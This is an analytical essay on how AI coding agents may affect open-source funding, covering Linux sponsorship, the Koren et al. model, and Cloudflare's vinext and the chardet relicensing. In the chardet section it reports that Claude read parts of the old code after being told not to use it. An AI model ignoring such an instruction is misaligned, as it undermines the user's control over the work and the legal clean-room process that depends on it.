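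In Lerner and Tirole's more testable version of the idea, a company should release a product's code if it would gain more profit on the complement than it would lose on the product. The best candidates are products that are losing to a competitor, because the company has little profit left to lose on them. The same reasoning applies to assigning programmers to somebody else's project. But other firms that sell complements also benefit, without sharing the cost. Lerner and Tirole therefore expected these subsidies to stay limited unless the firms that benefit could organise a consortium.

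A company can spend large sums on open-source software when its stake is big enough. IBM reportedly spent over $1 billion on open-source projects in 2001, according to Lerner and Tirole.

### Why rivals pay for Linux together

Linux is a clear case of competitors funding the same component. LWN, a news site that covers Linux development, counted at least 195 employers whose staff contributed to version 6.15 of the kernel, the core of the operating system. Intel's staff wrote 12.0% of the changes, Google's 6.7%, Red Hat's 6.1% and AMD's 6.0%. Intel and AMD sell competing processors. Red Hat competes with SUSE, which contributed 3.8%, to sell supported versions of Linux to businesses. People with no employer wrote only 6.4%, and LWN couldn't identify the employer for another 8.9%. Intel, Google, Red Hat and AMD led again in version 7.0, in 2026, which had 225 known employers.

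Companies have long paid to develop shared components such as the Linux kernel. By 2012, paid developers did 75% of the work on the kernel, according to the Linux Foundation's *Report reveals new data on Linux kernel development*, and the ten biggest sponsors included rivals such as Nokia and Samsung. The project has kept growing since. Corbet (2026) reported that version 6.19 had a record 2,141 developers, 333 of them first-time contributors.

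Some of this work helps one company much more than others. If Linux ran badly on AMD's processors, AMD would sell fewer of them, and Intel would have little reason to fix the problem. But improvements to shared parts of the kernel, such as memory management, help everyone's products, including a direct competitor's. *The Jukebox Mode of Innovation* (Henkel, 2006) offers a model of why companies that build Linux into their devices share such improvements voluntarily. In the model, two competing firms need the same two technologies but value them differently. One example would be two makers of security cameras, one known for long battery life and the other for sharp pictures. The first gains most from better power management and the second from better video code. If each company improves the part it cares about and publishes the result, it helps its rival a little in an area where the rival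 isn't trying to win, and gets the same kind of help in return.

Sharing also requires confidence that no participant will take the joint work private. Anyone who distributes a modified version of Linux must make the modified source code available under the same licence, so a rival can't sell an improved version while keeping its code secret. Netscape struggled to attract contributors to its browser partly because they lacked this confidence. The licence it first proposed would have let it use outsiders' contributions in a private product, and outside developers posted only about two dozen contributions in the first year. The code's parts were also so entangled that outsiders had trouble working on just one of them. A neutral foundation can help by holding the project on everyone's behalf.

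The return companies get from this arrangement is much harder to establish. Boysel and Lawson estimate that the 100 largest contributors to 385 Linux Foundation projects spent $3.9 billion from 2018 to 2025 and got $23.2 billion of value in return. But their model assumes that companies contribute only when they expect the benefits to exceed the costs, so it was bound to find a gain. The model also uses the returns that survey respondents reported to set the size of that gain, so its close match with the survey can't be outside confirmation, though the report treats it that way. The finding that five companies made well over a third of the investment is more reliable because it depends mainly on counting contributions.

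### Components that give nobody an advantage

All of these motives are strongest for software that is close to something a company sells. Respondents to the Linux Foundation survey named the kinds of open-source technology that were critical to their organisation and the kinds it contributed to.

| Technology | Critical to the organisation | Organisation contributes |
|---|---|---|
| Cloud and container tools | 60% | 32% |
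| Operating systems | 59% | 29% |
| Databases | 56% | 25% |
| Programming languages | 53% | 17% |
| Web frameworks | 44% | 26% |
| Software inside devices | 25% | 25% |

Fewer people answered the second question, so the columns aren't strictly comparable, but programming languages have the lowest contribution rate relative to their importance of the survey's 13 categories. That fits the theory, since a better Python helps every company that uses it and gives none of them an edge over the others. Device makers, at the other extreme, have to adapt shared code to their own hardware. The rate for languages may also be low because few engineers know how to work on one, and a mature language may not need many.

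Even so, programming languages are famous, and many engineers would love to have worked on one. The package that detects text encoding for the dental clinic's booking site offers contributors almost nothing. It has hardly any future plans to influence, and few companies need their own version. An engineer could learn most of what there is to learn from it in an afternoon, and the work wouldn't impress recruiters. The package complements nearly every product that handles text, so each company gets only a tiny share of the benefit. In the terms used above, G and R are both close to zero for each user, even if the package is worth a great deal to all of them together.

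Lerner and Tirole describe a model by Johnson in which each user decides whether to write code that all of them want. More users do not necessarily make the code more likely to be written, because each then has more reason to leave it to somebody else.

A simplified version with identical users shows how this happens. Suppose a fix would cost any one user $5,000 to make and is worth $10,000 to each of them. They decide independently, and each makes the fix with the same probability. In equilibrium, making it and waiting must be equally attractive, so the chance that none of the others will do it must be 5,000/10,000, or one half. With *n* users, the chance that nobody makes the fix is then

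(1/2)^(*n*/(*n* − 1))

The chance that nobody makes the fix is 25% with two users, 46% with ten and almost exactly 50% with a thousand, even though the total value of the fix rises from $20,000 with two users to $10 million with a thousand. The model applies when no user is large enough to make the fix regardless of what the others do, or when such a user doesn't know that it depends on the package.

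Whether companies pay depends on the kind of work as well as the component. Lerner and Tirole expected programmers to have less reason to provide technical support or keep new versions compatible with old ones, because this work does less for their reputation among other programmers. A company can overcome this by paying someone to do it, as many do for Linux. A consortium could do the same for smaller packages, but the companies would first have to find out which packages they have in common and agree on how to split the cost. For any one package, the meetings might cost more than the work itself.

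## The view that AI cuts maintainers off from paying users

Intel pays engineers to work on Linux whether or not anyone reads the documentation, but many smaller projects depend on visitors. Someone who gets stuck reading the instructions asks a question, and may end up buying a paid add-on, hiring the maintainer or recommending the software to colleagues. If the dental clinic's developer instead asks a coding agent for a calendar page, the agent picks and installs a calendar component without any of this happening, and the maintainer may gain nothing from the new user.

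*Vibe Coding Kills Open Source* (Koren, Békés and colleagues, January 2026) turns this worry into an economic model. "Vibe coding" is the paper's term for AI-mediated use, in which an agent selects and assembles open-source components and the person may never learn which ones. The Centre for Economic Policy Research reissued the paper that year as a discussion paper with the same abstract. The January version doesn't include the experiments with six coding models that Sam Learner of the Financial Times described in July, so the four economists have evidently extended their work.

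### Choosing a package and a way to use it

The model adapts a standard framework from international trade, in which firms that differ in quality compete for customers. Koren told Learner that the analogy works even where little money is involved, because "every developer wants their package to be popular".

Each user needs one package and picks the one that best suits the task. Better packages attract more users, but tasks differ, so no package wins everyone. If q is a package's quality, then

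share of users choosing a package = q^σ ÷ (sum of q^σ over all packages)

The parameter σ measures how readily users switch between packages. At σ = 1.5, a package twice as good as another attracts 2.8 times as many users. Users also benefit from having more packages, since each user is more likely to find one that closely fits their needs.

The user then decides whether to use the package directly, reading its documentation and perhaps noticing its paid products, or through an AI assistant. The share who choose AI is

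v = ζ^θ ÷ (1 + ζ^θ)

where ζ is the productivity of AI-mediated use relative to direct use, and θ measures how readily people switch between the two. With θ = 3, half of users choose AI when it is exactly as productive as direct use. When AI is a third more productive, 70% choose it, and when it is about twice as productive, 90% do.

Having both options makes a package more useful on average by a factor of u = (1 − v)^(−1/θ), which is 1.49 when v = 0.7.

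### Building, sharing and building again

A developer pays to build a project before knowing how good it will be. Most projects are mediocre, and a few are very good. Koren and colleagues model quality with a Pareto distribution, in which the chance that quality exceeds x times the minimum is x^(−γ). With γ = 3, one project in eight is more than twice as good as the minimum, and one in a thousand is more than ten times as good.

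Having seen the result, the developer decides whether to share it. Sharing has a cost, τ, which covers packaging, documentation and ongoing maintenance. The developer shares only if

π × number of users ≥ τ

where π is the reward per user. This reward includes reputation and career prospects as well as money. Learner once released a free tool that traces where rivers flow, shortly before interviewing at the Financial Times, and credits its success with getting him the job.

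The paper cites counts of JavaScript projects as evidence of this selection. Out of 13.4 million repositories in one database, developers had published about 840,000 as packages on npm, and other projects depended on only about 393,000. Many of the unpublished repositories were probably homework or experiments that nobody considered releasing, so the counts don't show that the effort of sharing put developers off.

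Developers keep starting new projects until the expected profit falls to zero. With the paper's parameter values, half of the reward that users generate then goes to building projects and half to sharing them. As a made-up example, if a million users generate an average reward of $10 each and sharing a package costs $10,000, the $5 million available for sharing can support 500 packages. If the average reward drops to $3, only $1.5 million is available, which can support 150.

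Existing software also makes new software cheaper to build:

cost of building = κ^(1 − β) × U^(−β)

Here κ is the cost of labour. U is the combined usefulness of all shared software, which depends on its average quality, its variety and the factor u. U is also the model's measure of users' welfare. With β = 1/3, making the shared stock 10% more useful lowers the cost of a new project by about 3%. Koren and colleagues call this feedback "software-begets-software". The same feedback raises the cost of new projects when the stock shrinks.

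In the model, open-source software is an underfunded public good even without AI. Developers create too few packages because they collect only a small share of the value that users get. The paper puts total development costs at about 0.1% of users' benefit.

### Cheaper building against lower reward

In the paper's short run, developers have AI but users still come to projects directly. At v = 0.7, existing packages become 1.49 times as useful to a developer, which lowers the cost of building by about 12%. Reward per user stays the same. The formulas give 16% more new projects and a 5% rise in the average quality of shared packages. The number of shared packages doesn't change, because it depends only on the reward and the cost of sharing, so more projects are used only by the people who write them.

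There are signs of this first stage. *The Customer Is the Builder* reports that measures of public software creation rose sharply around early 2025, when coding agents arrived. But nearly any theory in which coding gets easier would predict the same rise.

In the long run users switch to AI as well, and everything then turns on one assumption:

π = π̄ × (1 − v)

where π̄ is the reward per user before AI. Only direct users bring in any reward, so when 70% of use goes through AI, the average reward per user falls by 70%. The table shows each outcome as a percentage of its level before AI. In the formulas, δ = 1/σ − 1/θ, which is 1/3 at the paper's values, and η = 1 − β/γ, which is 8/9.

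| Outcome | Formula | v = 0.5 | v = 0.7 | v = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Packages shared (variety) | 1 − v | 50% | 30% | 10% |
| Projects started (entry) | (1 − v)^(1 + βδ/η) | 46% | 26% | 7% |
| Average quality of shared packages | (1 − v)^(βδ/(γη)) | 97% | 95% | 91% |
| Users' welfare | (1 − v)^(δ/η) | 77% | 64% | 42% |

Average quality barely moves. Users lose mainly because there are far fewer packages to choose from, and a 49% gain in the usefulness of each one doesn't make up for it. Quality falls a little because developers start fewer projects, which means fewer lucky successes and less competition for the weak ones. (The paper's introduction says the quality threshold for sharing rises, but in its equations the threshold and the average move together, so both fall.)

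The formulas also imply that, by the end of the process, building a project costs 16% more than it did before AI, because developers have so much less to build on. Few people who have used a coding agent would expect this increase.

### How far reward could fall

Koren and colleagues also calculate how much reward projects could lose before developers started fewer of them. To keep entry at its old level, reward per user must stay above

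(1 − v)^ω of its old level, where ω = (1/θ) ÷ (1/β + 1/σ − 1/γ)

With the paper's values, ω is 0.1. When v = 0.7, reward can therefore fall by only about 11% (0.3^0.1 ≈ 0.89), compared with 70% under the long-run assumption.

The gap could be closed if AI-mediated users brought in reward too. They make up 70% of users, so for total reward to fall by no more than 11%, each must bring in at least 84% as much as a direct user. Alternatively, AI-mediated users could bring in nothing if 84% of all reward came from sources that don't depend on how people use the software, such as foundation grants or enterprise licences.

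That 84% drops to about 77% when 90% of use goes through AI. In this model, so many people choose AI only if it is very productive, which also makes building software much cheaper. Projects therefore need less protection even though more users have gone, because entry can withstand a 21% fall in reward.

Keeping entry steady is a demanding target and may not be the right one. Users benefit from how useful the shared projects are, not from how many projects developers start. Together, the paper's equations imply that users are as well off as before AI as long as reward per user stays above (1 − v)^(σ/θ) of its old level. At v = 0.7 that is 55%, so reward could fall by 45%. Even if AI-mediated users brought in nothing, users would be no worse off if 35% of reward came from sources that don't depend on how people use the software. Developers would start only about half as many projects, but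 the better tools would make up for the loss. The paper's conclusion mentions σ/θ as a critical threshold for quality, but all its income targets concern entry.

### What the assumptions do

Variety falls to 30% in the model because reward is assumed to fall to 30%. The number of shared packages is proportional to reward divided by the cost of sharing, and the model holds that cost fixed.

So the result depends heavily on whether AI also changes the cost of sharing, which includes maintenance. If AI reduced that cost by 70% too, by writing documentation or testing releases, the number of packages wouldn't fall. Users' welfare would return to exactly its old level at these parameter values, though average quality would be lower. If AI instead overwhelmed maintainers with bad contributions, the cost would rise and the losses would be worse than in the table. The paper mistakenly says that a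 higher sharing cost raises entry, when its formula gives the opposite.

The model also holds the cost of labour fixed. It assumes that AI helps developers use existing packages but doesn't lower the cost of their own time, which was a strong assumption in January 2026 and is stronger now. Labour costs would have to fall to about a sixth of their current level to bring entry back to its old level, and there would still be only 30% as many shared packages. A drop that large is conceivable for typing code, but much harder to imagine for deciding what a library should do and answering its users. κ covers all of this work.

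The number of users is another fixed quantity. Suppose the manager of the dental clinic, who can't program, has an agent build a staff rota. She adds to AI-mediated use, but no maintainer loses anything, because she would never have read a package's documentation. If AI made the total number of users 3.3 times as large, there would be about as many direct users as before even if 70% of all users went through AI. But growth doesn't always make up for the loss. Visits to the documentation of Tailwind, a popular tool for styling web pages, fell by about 40% while its use kept growing.

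In the model, entry and variety fall whatever the values of θ and σ. Quality and welfare fall only if θ is larger than σ, meaning that people switch between direct and AI-mediated use of one package more readily than they switch between packages. Koren and colleagues find this plausible because both ways of using a package deliver the same functions. The assumption seems right for a programmer who could use a package either way, but it is wrong for the clinic's manager, who can't use the package directly.

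### Numbers borrowed from video games

Nobody has estimated σ for open-source packages. The paper's value of 1.5 comes from a study of how the variety of video games affected demand for consoles in the United States between 1994 and 2002. Koren and colleagues think open-source packages are harder to substitute for one another than games are, which would make 1.5 an upper limit and their estimate of the damage too low.

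That may be true of databases. But for many small jobs, several libraries do nearly the same thing, and an agent can swap one for another in minutes. This difference greatly affects welfare, which at v = 0.7 would fall to about 44% of its old level if σ = 1.1, but only to about 92% if σ = 2.5. Both figures keep γ at twice σ, the ratio the paper takes from data on GitHub stars, a kind of public bookmark. The ratio is uncertain, because the paper's regressions give about 2 for the most popular repositories and 1.1 for the full sample, but changing it has little effect on welfare.

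The estimate of θ comes from experiments in which coding assistants raised programmers' productivity by 26% to 56%. Those experiments tested earlier tools, including GitHub Copilot, which mostly helped programmers write code in projects they were already working on. They are weak evidence about people who hand the whole job to AI, including the choice of packages.

Better estimates are difficult to get. METR (2026), a research group that evaluates AI systems, had found that experienced open-source developers took about 20% longer on tasks when they used the AI tools of early 2025. In August 2025, it began another experiment with newer tools, but many developers declined to take part because they didn't want to work without AI. METR judged the results unreliable and thought their refusal probably made the measured speed-up too small.

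The 70% share of AI-mediated use is an illustration. The paper cites an estimate that AI wrote about 29% of new Python functions by contributors in the United States at the end of 2024. But a programmer can have AI write a function and still read the package's documentation, report its bugs and pay for its hosted version. The model depends on the share of use in which AI has replaced that contact. The closest evidence in the paper is that ChatGPT reduced activity on the question-and-answer site Stack Overflow by about 25% within six months, but most of the lost questions would not have earned maintainers any money.

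### Critical projects and company-paid teams

Each package in the model has one developer, or a team that acts as one, and in the long run direct users supply all the reward. Many critical projects work differently. Companies pay for most of the work on the Linux kernel, and they have just as much reason to pay when a programmer stops reading its documentation. In the model's terms, nearly all of Linux's income already comes from sources that don't depend on how people use it.

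Koren and colleagues say that enterprise and foundation funding falls well short of the required 84% in many parts of open source, but they give no breakdown. The closest figure they cite is a market research estimate that large enterprises accounted for more than 69% of spending on open-source services in 2022. This can't be compared with the 84% because it doesn't count reputation or the income of independent maintainers. But wages are the largest source of funding for maintenance, so a lot of open-source work is probably safer than the long-run result implies, especially in the large projects where companies concentrate their engineers.

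Even before AI agents, hardly anyone chose the clinic booking site's text-encoding detector by name or read its documentation, so it had little income from visitors for AI to take away. Koren and colleagues acknowledge that packages in their model differ only in quality, whereas real infrastructure often has many dependent projects and little visibility. They expect AI to affect different kinds of package to different degrees.

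The model still gives some idea of which packages developers would stop sharing first. If reward per user fell to 30% of its level before AI, and developers had not yet changed what they build, the least popular 70% of existing packages would no longer be worth sharing. Those packages had about 45% of all use, and their users would move to the remaining ones. Once developers had fully adjusted, a surviving package of a given quality would have 3.6 times as many users as before AI and earn its developer about 8% more in total. A famous project that depends on visitors for its income could therefore end up earning slightly more, if it survived the transition. The model compares only the states before AI and after full adjustment, so it can't show how long the transition would take.

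The most exposed critical projects are probably those maintained by a small company that funds the work by selling something to the people who visit. A project with safe funding could still struggle to find new maintainers. They often start as users who report a fault and then send a fix, and a user whose agent works around the fault never takes that step. The paper's broad meaning of "engagement" includes developers being discovered, but its single reward per user doesn't separately account for recruiting successors, which may matter more than income for a project with one tired maintainer.

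### One business model among several

Whitacre (2026), in *Fueling Open Source with Vibes & Money*, accepts that the mechanism is real and has already hurt people, but objects to the title. He argues that selling things to people who read the documentation is one business model alongside open source, and that its decline would not kill open source, which is a way for a community to develop software. He prefers to say that Tailwind's company subsidises the Tailwind project, since the project is separate from the company and its sales.

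Whitacre cites OpenClaw, which Peter Steinberger built largely with AI, as evidence of open source's vitality. Within three months it had become the 14th most popular project on GitHub by stars, ahead of the official copy of Linux, and Steinberger was moving it to a foundation instead of turning it into a business. Whitacre helps run two schemes for funding open source, so he has a stake in the argument, but that stake is unlikely to make him play down the need for money.

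Whitacre is right about the word. But a burst of stars for a new project shows enthusiasm, which exciting software has never lacked, and is little evidence of who will be fixing it in five years. When a company that subsidises a project fails, the code remains free, but the people who maintained it need another job. The dispute matters most for upkeep, where the distinction between the project and its funder is less reassuring than he suggests.

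People also have different motives for publishing code. *The value of open source* (Bleasel, 2026) divides them into those building a company or product, those who want to look like contributors, and those who enjoy making other developers' lives easier and expect nothing back. Bleasel thinks the question of whether open source still makes sense is mostly about companies. The model's single reward per user fits companies fairly well, and also people seeking a reputation. It fits badly for people who would have shared their code anyway, though even they need free time to maintain it.

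So far, 72% of commercial open-source companies have described AI's effect on them as positive on balance, according to a Linux Foundation announcement that Slashdot's *How Will AI Affect Open Source Development?* (2026) linked to in November. This is some evidence against the long-run result arriving soon. But the model also predicts a positive effect during the period when AI has cut developers' costs and most paying customers still come directly. The figure also leaves out companies that had already closed.

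Koren and colleagues acknowledge that they leave out companies that sell software by subscription, which can charge for access however the customer uses it. They also leave out most collaboration between developers, though they think adding it would make little difference, and network effects beyond the software-begets-software loop, which could speed up a decline. In the abstract, they limit the loss of welfare to the case where maintainers earn only from direct engagement, but the title omits this condition. They write that open source "cannot survive widespread AI adoption" under that condition, but they describe the paper as a call to action and want AI-mediated users to start generating income for maintainers.

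## The view that companies will rebuild what they used to share

In Koren and colleagues' model, agents keep installing shared packages, and maintainers lose only their contact with users. Some programmers expect a bigger change, because a company whose agent can write exactly the code it needs may not install the package at all.

### The case for writing your own

The software engineer Patrick Debois increasingly has AI write his small tools instead of looking for open-source libraries. In *Building My Own Tools Instead of Reusing*, he says this gets him what he wants faster than reading someone else's code and adapting to its author's decisions, and that he no longer depends on other people's priorities. He accepts that maintenance is a concern but thinks AI makes it easier too. He limits the argument to smaller applications, such as programs that connect other programs.

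A general library also includes features for every kind of user. The text-encoding package behind the dental clinic's booking site recognises dozens of encodings, but the site may only ever need two. Each dependency is a security risk too. If a company's agent had written simple logging code for a program instead of using Log4j, the company would not have had to replace Log4j in that program when the Log4Shell vulnerability was disclosed. However, its own code could have had other flaws, and nobody outside the company would have been looking for them.

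Steve Faulkner, an engineering director at the internet company Cloudflare, argues in *How we rebuilt Next.js with AI in one week* that programmers built many layers of software because people can't hold a whole system in their heads. He says an AI model that can keep track of the whole system needs only a specification and a foundation to build on. He expects some of those layers to disappear, though he admits it isn't clear which ones.

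Mark Headd, a former chief data officer of Philadelphia, applies similar reasoning to governments in All Things Open's *How AI Is changing government technology collaboration forever*. All fifty US states need software for unemployment insurance, and the usual advice is to build it once and share it. This is difficult because each state has its own rules, and many lack the staff to understand and maintain another state's code. Software that separates the common parts from the local rules costs more to build, and the agency paying for it gets little of the benefit. Now that code is cheap to produce, Headd proposes that governments share specifications, tests and knowledge of how their programmes work. Each could then generate its own code and regenerate it when the rules change.

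This is a good argument about benefits systems, which are full of local policy. It applies less to the components underneath, since a state that generated its own system would still run it on a shared database and write it in a shared programming language. Someone would also have to check that the new version pays everybody the right amount. Headd thinks AI has made existing code easier to understand, whereas Debois thinks it is as hard as before. If Headd is right, AI makes shared code easier to adopt as well as to replace.

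### When private code becomes cheaper

Suppose AI cuts the building cost for the hypothetical company in the earlier comparison by 90%, from $2 million to $200,000. The five-year outcome then depends on how much the $300,000 yearly cost of private upkeep falls.

| Choice | Before AI | Own upkeep falls by 50% | Own upkeep falls by 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Build its own | $3,500,000 | $950,000 | $500,000 |
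| Share and pay | $550,000 | $550,000 | $550,000 |
| Share and free ride | $50,000 | $50,000 | $50,000 |

Upkeep determines whether rebuilding is cheaper than sharing. Even if the agent built the component for free, the cost of maintaining it privately would have to fall by more than 63% before rebuilding became cheaper than sharing a component and paying toward it.

The table also favors rebuilding because it assumes AI doesn't reduce the cost of shared upkeep. If AI cut that cost by 80% too, the company's part would be $20,000 a year and sharing would cost $150,000 in total. Rebuilding therefore makes financial sense only if AI saves much more on private upkeep than on shared upkeep. That could happen when a company uses only a small part of a large library, since its own version would have fewer features to test and no outside contributions to review.

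Free riding is the cheapest option throughout the table. In the last column, rebuilding saves a paying company $50,000 and costs a free rider $450,000, so if users left a project to save money, most of them would be paying companies. Those companies could already save far more by not paying, and many contribute because they want influence over the project. A private version gives them complete control, which may be the better reason to expect some of them to leave. For a free rider, rebuilding saves money only if the whole job costs less than integrating the shared component, as it may for tools as small as Debois's.

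### Cloudflare's copy of Next.js

Next.js is a popular open-source framework for building websites. Its developer, Vercel, sells hosting for sites built with it. Cloudflare also sells hosting, but Next.js sites were awkward to run on its servers. Cloudflare and other companies had put a lot of work into OpenNext, a project that adapts Next.js's output for other hosts, and new versions of Next.js kept creating more work.

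On 13 February 2026 Faulkner started building a replacement, called vinext, with Anthropic's Claude. He spent a couple of hours planning the architecture with the model and then gave it one task at a time. The agent wrote the code and its tests. He merged the result if the tests passed, and otherwise gave the agent the error messages to try again. Other agents reviewed the changes. He regularly had to correct code that looked right but didn't behave like Next.js.

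Basic page rendering worked by the first evening, and by the third day vinext could deploy working sites to Cloudflare's servers. It covered 94% of Next.js's programming interface in under a week, over more than 800 sessions. The AI usage cost about $1,100, not counting Faulkner's time. Cloudflare had tried the same thing once before without AI and failed.

Faulkner credits four conditions and thinks the project would have gone much less well if any one had been missing. Next.js had extensive documentation, which the model had seen in training. It also had thousands of tests, some of which Faulkner ported to check that vinext behaved the same way. Vite, an open-source tool that turns source code into a finished website, handled the hard parts of the build. The models had also recently become good enough to do the work. Vercel, which develops Next.js, had supplied the documentation and tests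 itself.

The week's work was a prototype. Forrester's *When The Agents Take The Keyboard* repeats the usual warning that big rewrites throw away years of hidden bug fixes and security patches. In vinext's first week, Vercel reported seven vulnerabilities and the security company Hacktron found 24, one of which leaked users' sessions between requests, according to Bleasel. ITWriting's *Cloudflare’s vinext project reaches beta 1* noted that the first beta came some 20 weeks after the announcement. Cloudflare's *Next.js applications, powered by Vite* (2026) announced a production-ready version 1.0 on 28 September, more than seven months after Faulkner's first commit. Cloudflare now recommends vinext as the default way to run Next.js applications on its platform.

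Next.js's licence had always allowed Cloudflare to copy the code, but AI made it cheap to write a version, vinext, that suited Cloudflare's servers. Vinext still relies on Vercel's work, because Cloudflare's agents follow the newest Next.js code every day. Vercel pays people to decide what the framework should do next, and Cloudflare benefits from those decisions without using the code. That weakens a company's incentive to publish a framework like Next.js to attract hosting customers.

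Cloudflare still uses and pays for shared components. It published vinext as open source and invited other hosting companies to contribute. In June it hired everyone at VoidZero, the company behind Vite, and committed $1 million to a fund for Vite's maintainers and contributors, as Evan You and Faulkner announced in *VoidZero is joining Cloudflare*. Its agents also spent two months rebuilding WordPress, the website publishing system. The resulting system, EmDash, runs on Astro, another open-source framework, according to Cloudflare's April announcement, *Introducing EmDash* (2026). In both rebuilds, the agents replaced one layer and built on the shared layer below it.

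### tldraw's tests and Cal.com's code

Soon after the vinext announcement, the developers of tldraw, a library for drawing on web pages, proposed moving their tests to a private repository, though tldraw's Steve Ruiz later said the proposal was "more of a joke". An agent could use public tests to reproduce the library without copying its code. Willison (2026), in *tldraw issue*, first reported the proposal as a real plan, then added a correction after Ruiz's reply. Ruiz explained that moving the tests would slow down tldraw's own developers, and that the product's value lay in making good decisions about it, however the code was written.

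tldraw kept its tests public. Companies need a paid licence to use tldraw in a finished product, so it isn't open source in the usual sense and has more to lose from being copied than most open-source projects do. Even so, hiding the tests didn't seem worth the trouble. tldraw still publishes its code, though it isn't accepting contributions from outsiders.

Cal.com, which makes scheduling software, moved its main product to closed source in April 2026, after publishing the code for five years as an open alternative to the booking service Calendly. In *Cal.com is going closed source. Here's why*, its chief executive, Bailey Pumfleet, gave security as the only reason. He said attackers can use AI to scan public code systematically for flaws, and compared publishing the code to handing them "the blueprints to the vault". Cal.com left a smaller version, Cal.diy, under an open licence, and Pumfleet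 hopes to return to open source one day. FOSS Force reported that he posted "Open source is dead" on LinkedIn the day after the announcement, and it doubted that hiding the code would work as well as he expected.

There may also have been a commercial motive. Bleasel points out that an agent can now reproduce an open, cheaper alternative to a paid product, but Pumfleet didn't mention copying. Not every company in the same position agreed with him. Discourse, which makes open-source forum software, replied within days that it would stay open.

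Cal.com can still use other people's open-source code after closing its own product. AI can therefore weaken a company's reasons to publish code without weakening its reasons to use shared components, and if many companies reacted like Cal.com, there would be more free riders. But Cal.com was protecting a finished application that holds customers' data. The maintainers of a Python library have no such data to protect, and they can't easily hide the code, because users download it to run it.

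### Rewriting around a licence

Some open-source licences, including Linux's, are copyleft, meaning that modified versions must stay under the same licence. Permissive licences, such as the MIT licence, require little more than credit. Both kinds rest on copyright, which covers the code as written but leaves others free to write a different program that does the same job. To reduce the legal risk, engineers use a "clean room", in which one team studies the old program and describes what it does, and another team that has never seen the code writes the new one. This used to be slow and expensive. Ronacher (2026), in *AI And The Ship of Theseus*, argues that copyleft depended on this friction, which has now largely gone. He prefers permissive licences and is rewriting readline, a copyleft library.

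The best-known test so far involves chardet, a Python package that detects text encoding and has more than 130 million downloads a month. Mark Pilgrim published it in 2006 under the LGPL, a copyleft licence that kept it out of the standard library that comes with Python. Dan Blanchard has maintained it in his spare time since 2012. In early 2026 he had Claude rewrite it in five days, and in March he released the result as version 7.0.0 under the MIT licence. Pilgrim objected that Blanchard knew the original code too well for this to be a clean-room rewrite, and so had no right to change the licence.

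Blanchard later published the records of his sessions with Claude. He had started with an empty repository and told Claude not to use the old code. Claude read some of it anyway, including a 567-line file that Blanchard had mostly written himself. It read that file two days after finishing the new detection engine. Claude had also seen chardet in training and could describe its design in detail, with some errors. Yet a plagiarism checker found an average similarity of only 0.04% between versions 6.0.0 and 7.0.0, compared with over 80% for most earlier pairs of releases.

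Low similarity between the old and new code may not settle whether the new program is derived from the old one. Corbet (2026), in *The relicensing of chardet*, points out that a translation into another programming language would also look very different, yet most people would still consider it derived from the original. Blanchard answers that the new program works differently, passing text through a series of filters, while the old one ran many detectors side by side. US courts compare only what remains after setting aside ideas, standard techniques and anything the task dictates. Richard Fontana, who co-wrote version 3 of the LGPL, said in a comment quoted by Willison that he sees no basis for requiring that licence here. The open-source lawyer Heather Meeker, in *The Chardet Controversy*, thinks he is probably right.

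No court has ruled on an AI-assisted rewrite, so nobody knows how much a model's earlier exposure to the code matters. It is also unsettled whether anyone owns the copyright in code that AI wrote. Ronacher thinks a court might rule that all such code is in the public domain, though he considers that unlikely. In that case, a company that rewrote a library with AI couldn't stop others from copying its version. Blanchard avoided the issue by switching to a licence that places no conditions on users.

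For funding, copyleft matters most where it gives competitors the confidence to work together, as it does for Linux. Cheap rewriting could undermine that confidence. Meeker doubts that it will often be worthwhile, because a rewrite made only to escape copyleft is in effect a fork, and maintaining a fork nearly always costs more than complying with the licence. This argument is persuasive for the Linux kernel, where about 2,000 developers work on each version, but much less so for chardet, whose new version has about 4,000 lines. Companies that use licences to stop competitors from hosting their product, as Sentry does, face the same problem, and Bleasel wouldn't rely on a licence as the main protection for much longer.

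### From fewer users to less funding

The software company madewithlove argues in an essay that rebuilding shared code weakens open source. In its example, an engineer who once would have installed a package to check email addresses now asks an AI model for the code. Fewer people then depend on the package, so fewer contribute to it, and its maintainers burn out sooner. The essay offers no data, and some steps in the argument have better evidence than others.

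Agents have been observed to make private versions cheap, at least for well-documented software with good tests. First-hand accounts, such as Debois's, also describe engineers skipping packages, but they can't show how common this is.

The claim that fewer users means fewer sponsors is only an argument so far. Most users never paid, so a project can lose many of them without losing any money. If a company pays through a service such as thanks.dev and stops using one component, that component's share goes to the others. One maintainer loses income, but the total stays the same unless the company also cuts its budget. Losing a company that assigns engineers to a project would do far more harm, but Cloudflare's rebuild coincided with more spending on Vite.

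Nobody in these accounts has measured a fall in returned fixes either, but the mechanism is more plausible. An engineer who repairs a private function has no project to send the repair to. Outside fixes don't reach private copies either. When the Log4j vulnerability was disclosed, Google could count the packages that depended on it, and their maintainers could install a corrected version. No registry lists the thousands of slightly different email checkers in companies' own code. Some projects, such as tldraw, do now receive fewer outside fixes, but because they have stopped accepting them, not because users have left.

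Maintainer burnout could rise or fall. A package with fewer users gets fewer questions and complaints, but it still has to work with every new version of Python, and fewer people are available to help.

The amount of funding at risk also depends on which components companies replace. Small packages are the easiest to rebuild, and most of them had little funding anyway. Companies spend far more on the kernel and other large shared systems, which would cost the most to maintain privately.

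## The view that shared components become more valuable

Making software easier to build can also raise demand for the shared components it runs on. A booking site that an AI agent builds for a dental clinic in an afternoon still needs a database, a web server and an encryption library. If many more people can have such sites built, demand for these components will grow. On this view, code that people have good reason to trust stays scarce even as code in general becomes plentiful.

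### Assembling proven parts

Mitchell Hashimoto, who created the open-source terminal Ghostty, argued in *The Building Block Economy* (2026) that AI is only "okay" at building everything from scratch but very good at joining proven, well-documented components. He says agents use existing components unless told not to. Human programmers have always preferred this approach too, but they had to understand each component well enough to connect it to the others. He thinks agents have removed that obstacle.

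The programs that agents assemble can be rough. Someone making a program for a dozen people doesn't have to weigh each feature against the needs of millions, so they can work fast and accept some flaws. Hashimoto expects the shared components to need higher standards, because so many of these programs depend on them.

Hashimoto's figures come from his own project, the terminal Ghostty. After 18 months, it was receiving a million update checks a day from Macs. Libghostty, a library that lets other developers put the terminal inside their own programs, reached "multiple millions" of daily users in two months. Hashimoto acknowledges that both counts are rough. Ghostty doesn't track its users, so the first figure leaves out Linux, and the second relies on totals that makers of other programs have shared with him. Growth that fast probably came from programs that already had many users and switched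 to the library. If so, it is good evidence that a library can spread faster than an application, but weaker evidence that agents are the reason.

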